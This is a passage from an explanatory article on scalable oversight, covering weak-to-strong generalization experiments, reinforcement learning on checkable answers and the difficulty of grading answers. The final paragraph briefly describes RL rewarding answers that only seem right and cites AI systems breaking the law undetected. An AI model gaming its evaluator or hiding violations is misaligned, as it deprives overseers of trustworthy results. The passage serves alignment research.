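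(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, although how much better depended on the task:

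- On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing when it was very small.
- In predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

The last result matters most for training chatbots, because developers use such predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary human feedback will probably not be enough to train models much more capable than people.

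The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the wrong labels more closely. To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favours confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, it helped to add two models of intermediate size between supervisor and student. Each learned from the model before it and labelled examples for the next. This is similar to leapfrogging, but with increasingly large models instead of increasingly large problems.

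These results also depend on elicitation. Burns and colleagues expect the supervisor to bring out what the large model can already do, and warn that pretraining on human text may make this artificially easy. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect mathematically, but assumes that the large model has already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining. The large model may also copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than those of a small supervisor model, because pretraining text contains so many examples of human reasoning.

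The labels can contain errors when the test examples also differ from the training ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students in this situation often did worse than their supervisors. The proposed remedy is to use several supervisors and learn how much weight to give each.

### Answers that a program can check

Developers now also train language models by RL on problems where a program can check the answer, for instance by running code or comparing a number with the known result. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, so the limits of human ability matter less. People have to supply a problem and a reliable check, and for some kinds of problem they can do this at any size. *RLVE* (2025) describes tasks, such as sorting lists, for which a program generates harder problems whenever the model masters the current ones.

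The model still has to find a correct answer by itself before RL can reinforce it. If it solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, that chance falls to 0.8%. To address this, *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in simpler forms until the model starts to get rewards. Easy problems therefore remain useful for helping the model learn to solve hard ones, but they do not replace them.

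Researchers again disagree about whether RL teaches new skills or elicits existing ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that RL mainly reinforces answers that were already likely. Models improved on problems they already had a good chance of solving and got worse at some others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured how many problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems reduced this number, while training on hard ones increased it but gradually made the model worse at easy ones.

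That result favours hard problems, but other studies favour easier ones. In the 2024 experiments by Sun and colleagues, models trained with RL on hard problems alone did worse on hard tests than models trained on easy problems alone (9.2% against 14.1% with the first collection). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time and looked at which internal features became stronger. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened features related to reasoning, while the hardest ones mostly strengthened features related to wordy filler. The findings may be compatible, because "hard" is relative to the model. A model that solves a problem in a tenth of its attempts can learn from it, but a model that never solves the same problem gets no useful reward.

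Many answers are difficult to check even when the correct one is known. Two formulas can look different and still be equal, so a program that compares them character by character would reject a correct answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model to compare answers and finds that a strong model matters more when answers are harder to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that estimate the quality of each step from checks of the final answer, so that people don't have to grade the steps. Both approaches still need a known correct answer.

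For a legal argument, a research plan or a claim that a large program is safe to run, there may be no such answer. Developers then have to rely on human judgement or on an evaluator trained on cases that people could judge, so the limits of human ability matter again. RL can make this worse, because it rewards whatever the evaluator scores highly, including answers that only seem right. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Without correct labels for such cases, nobody can measure the method's accuracy on them, and its failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.
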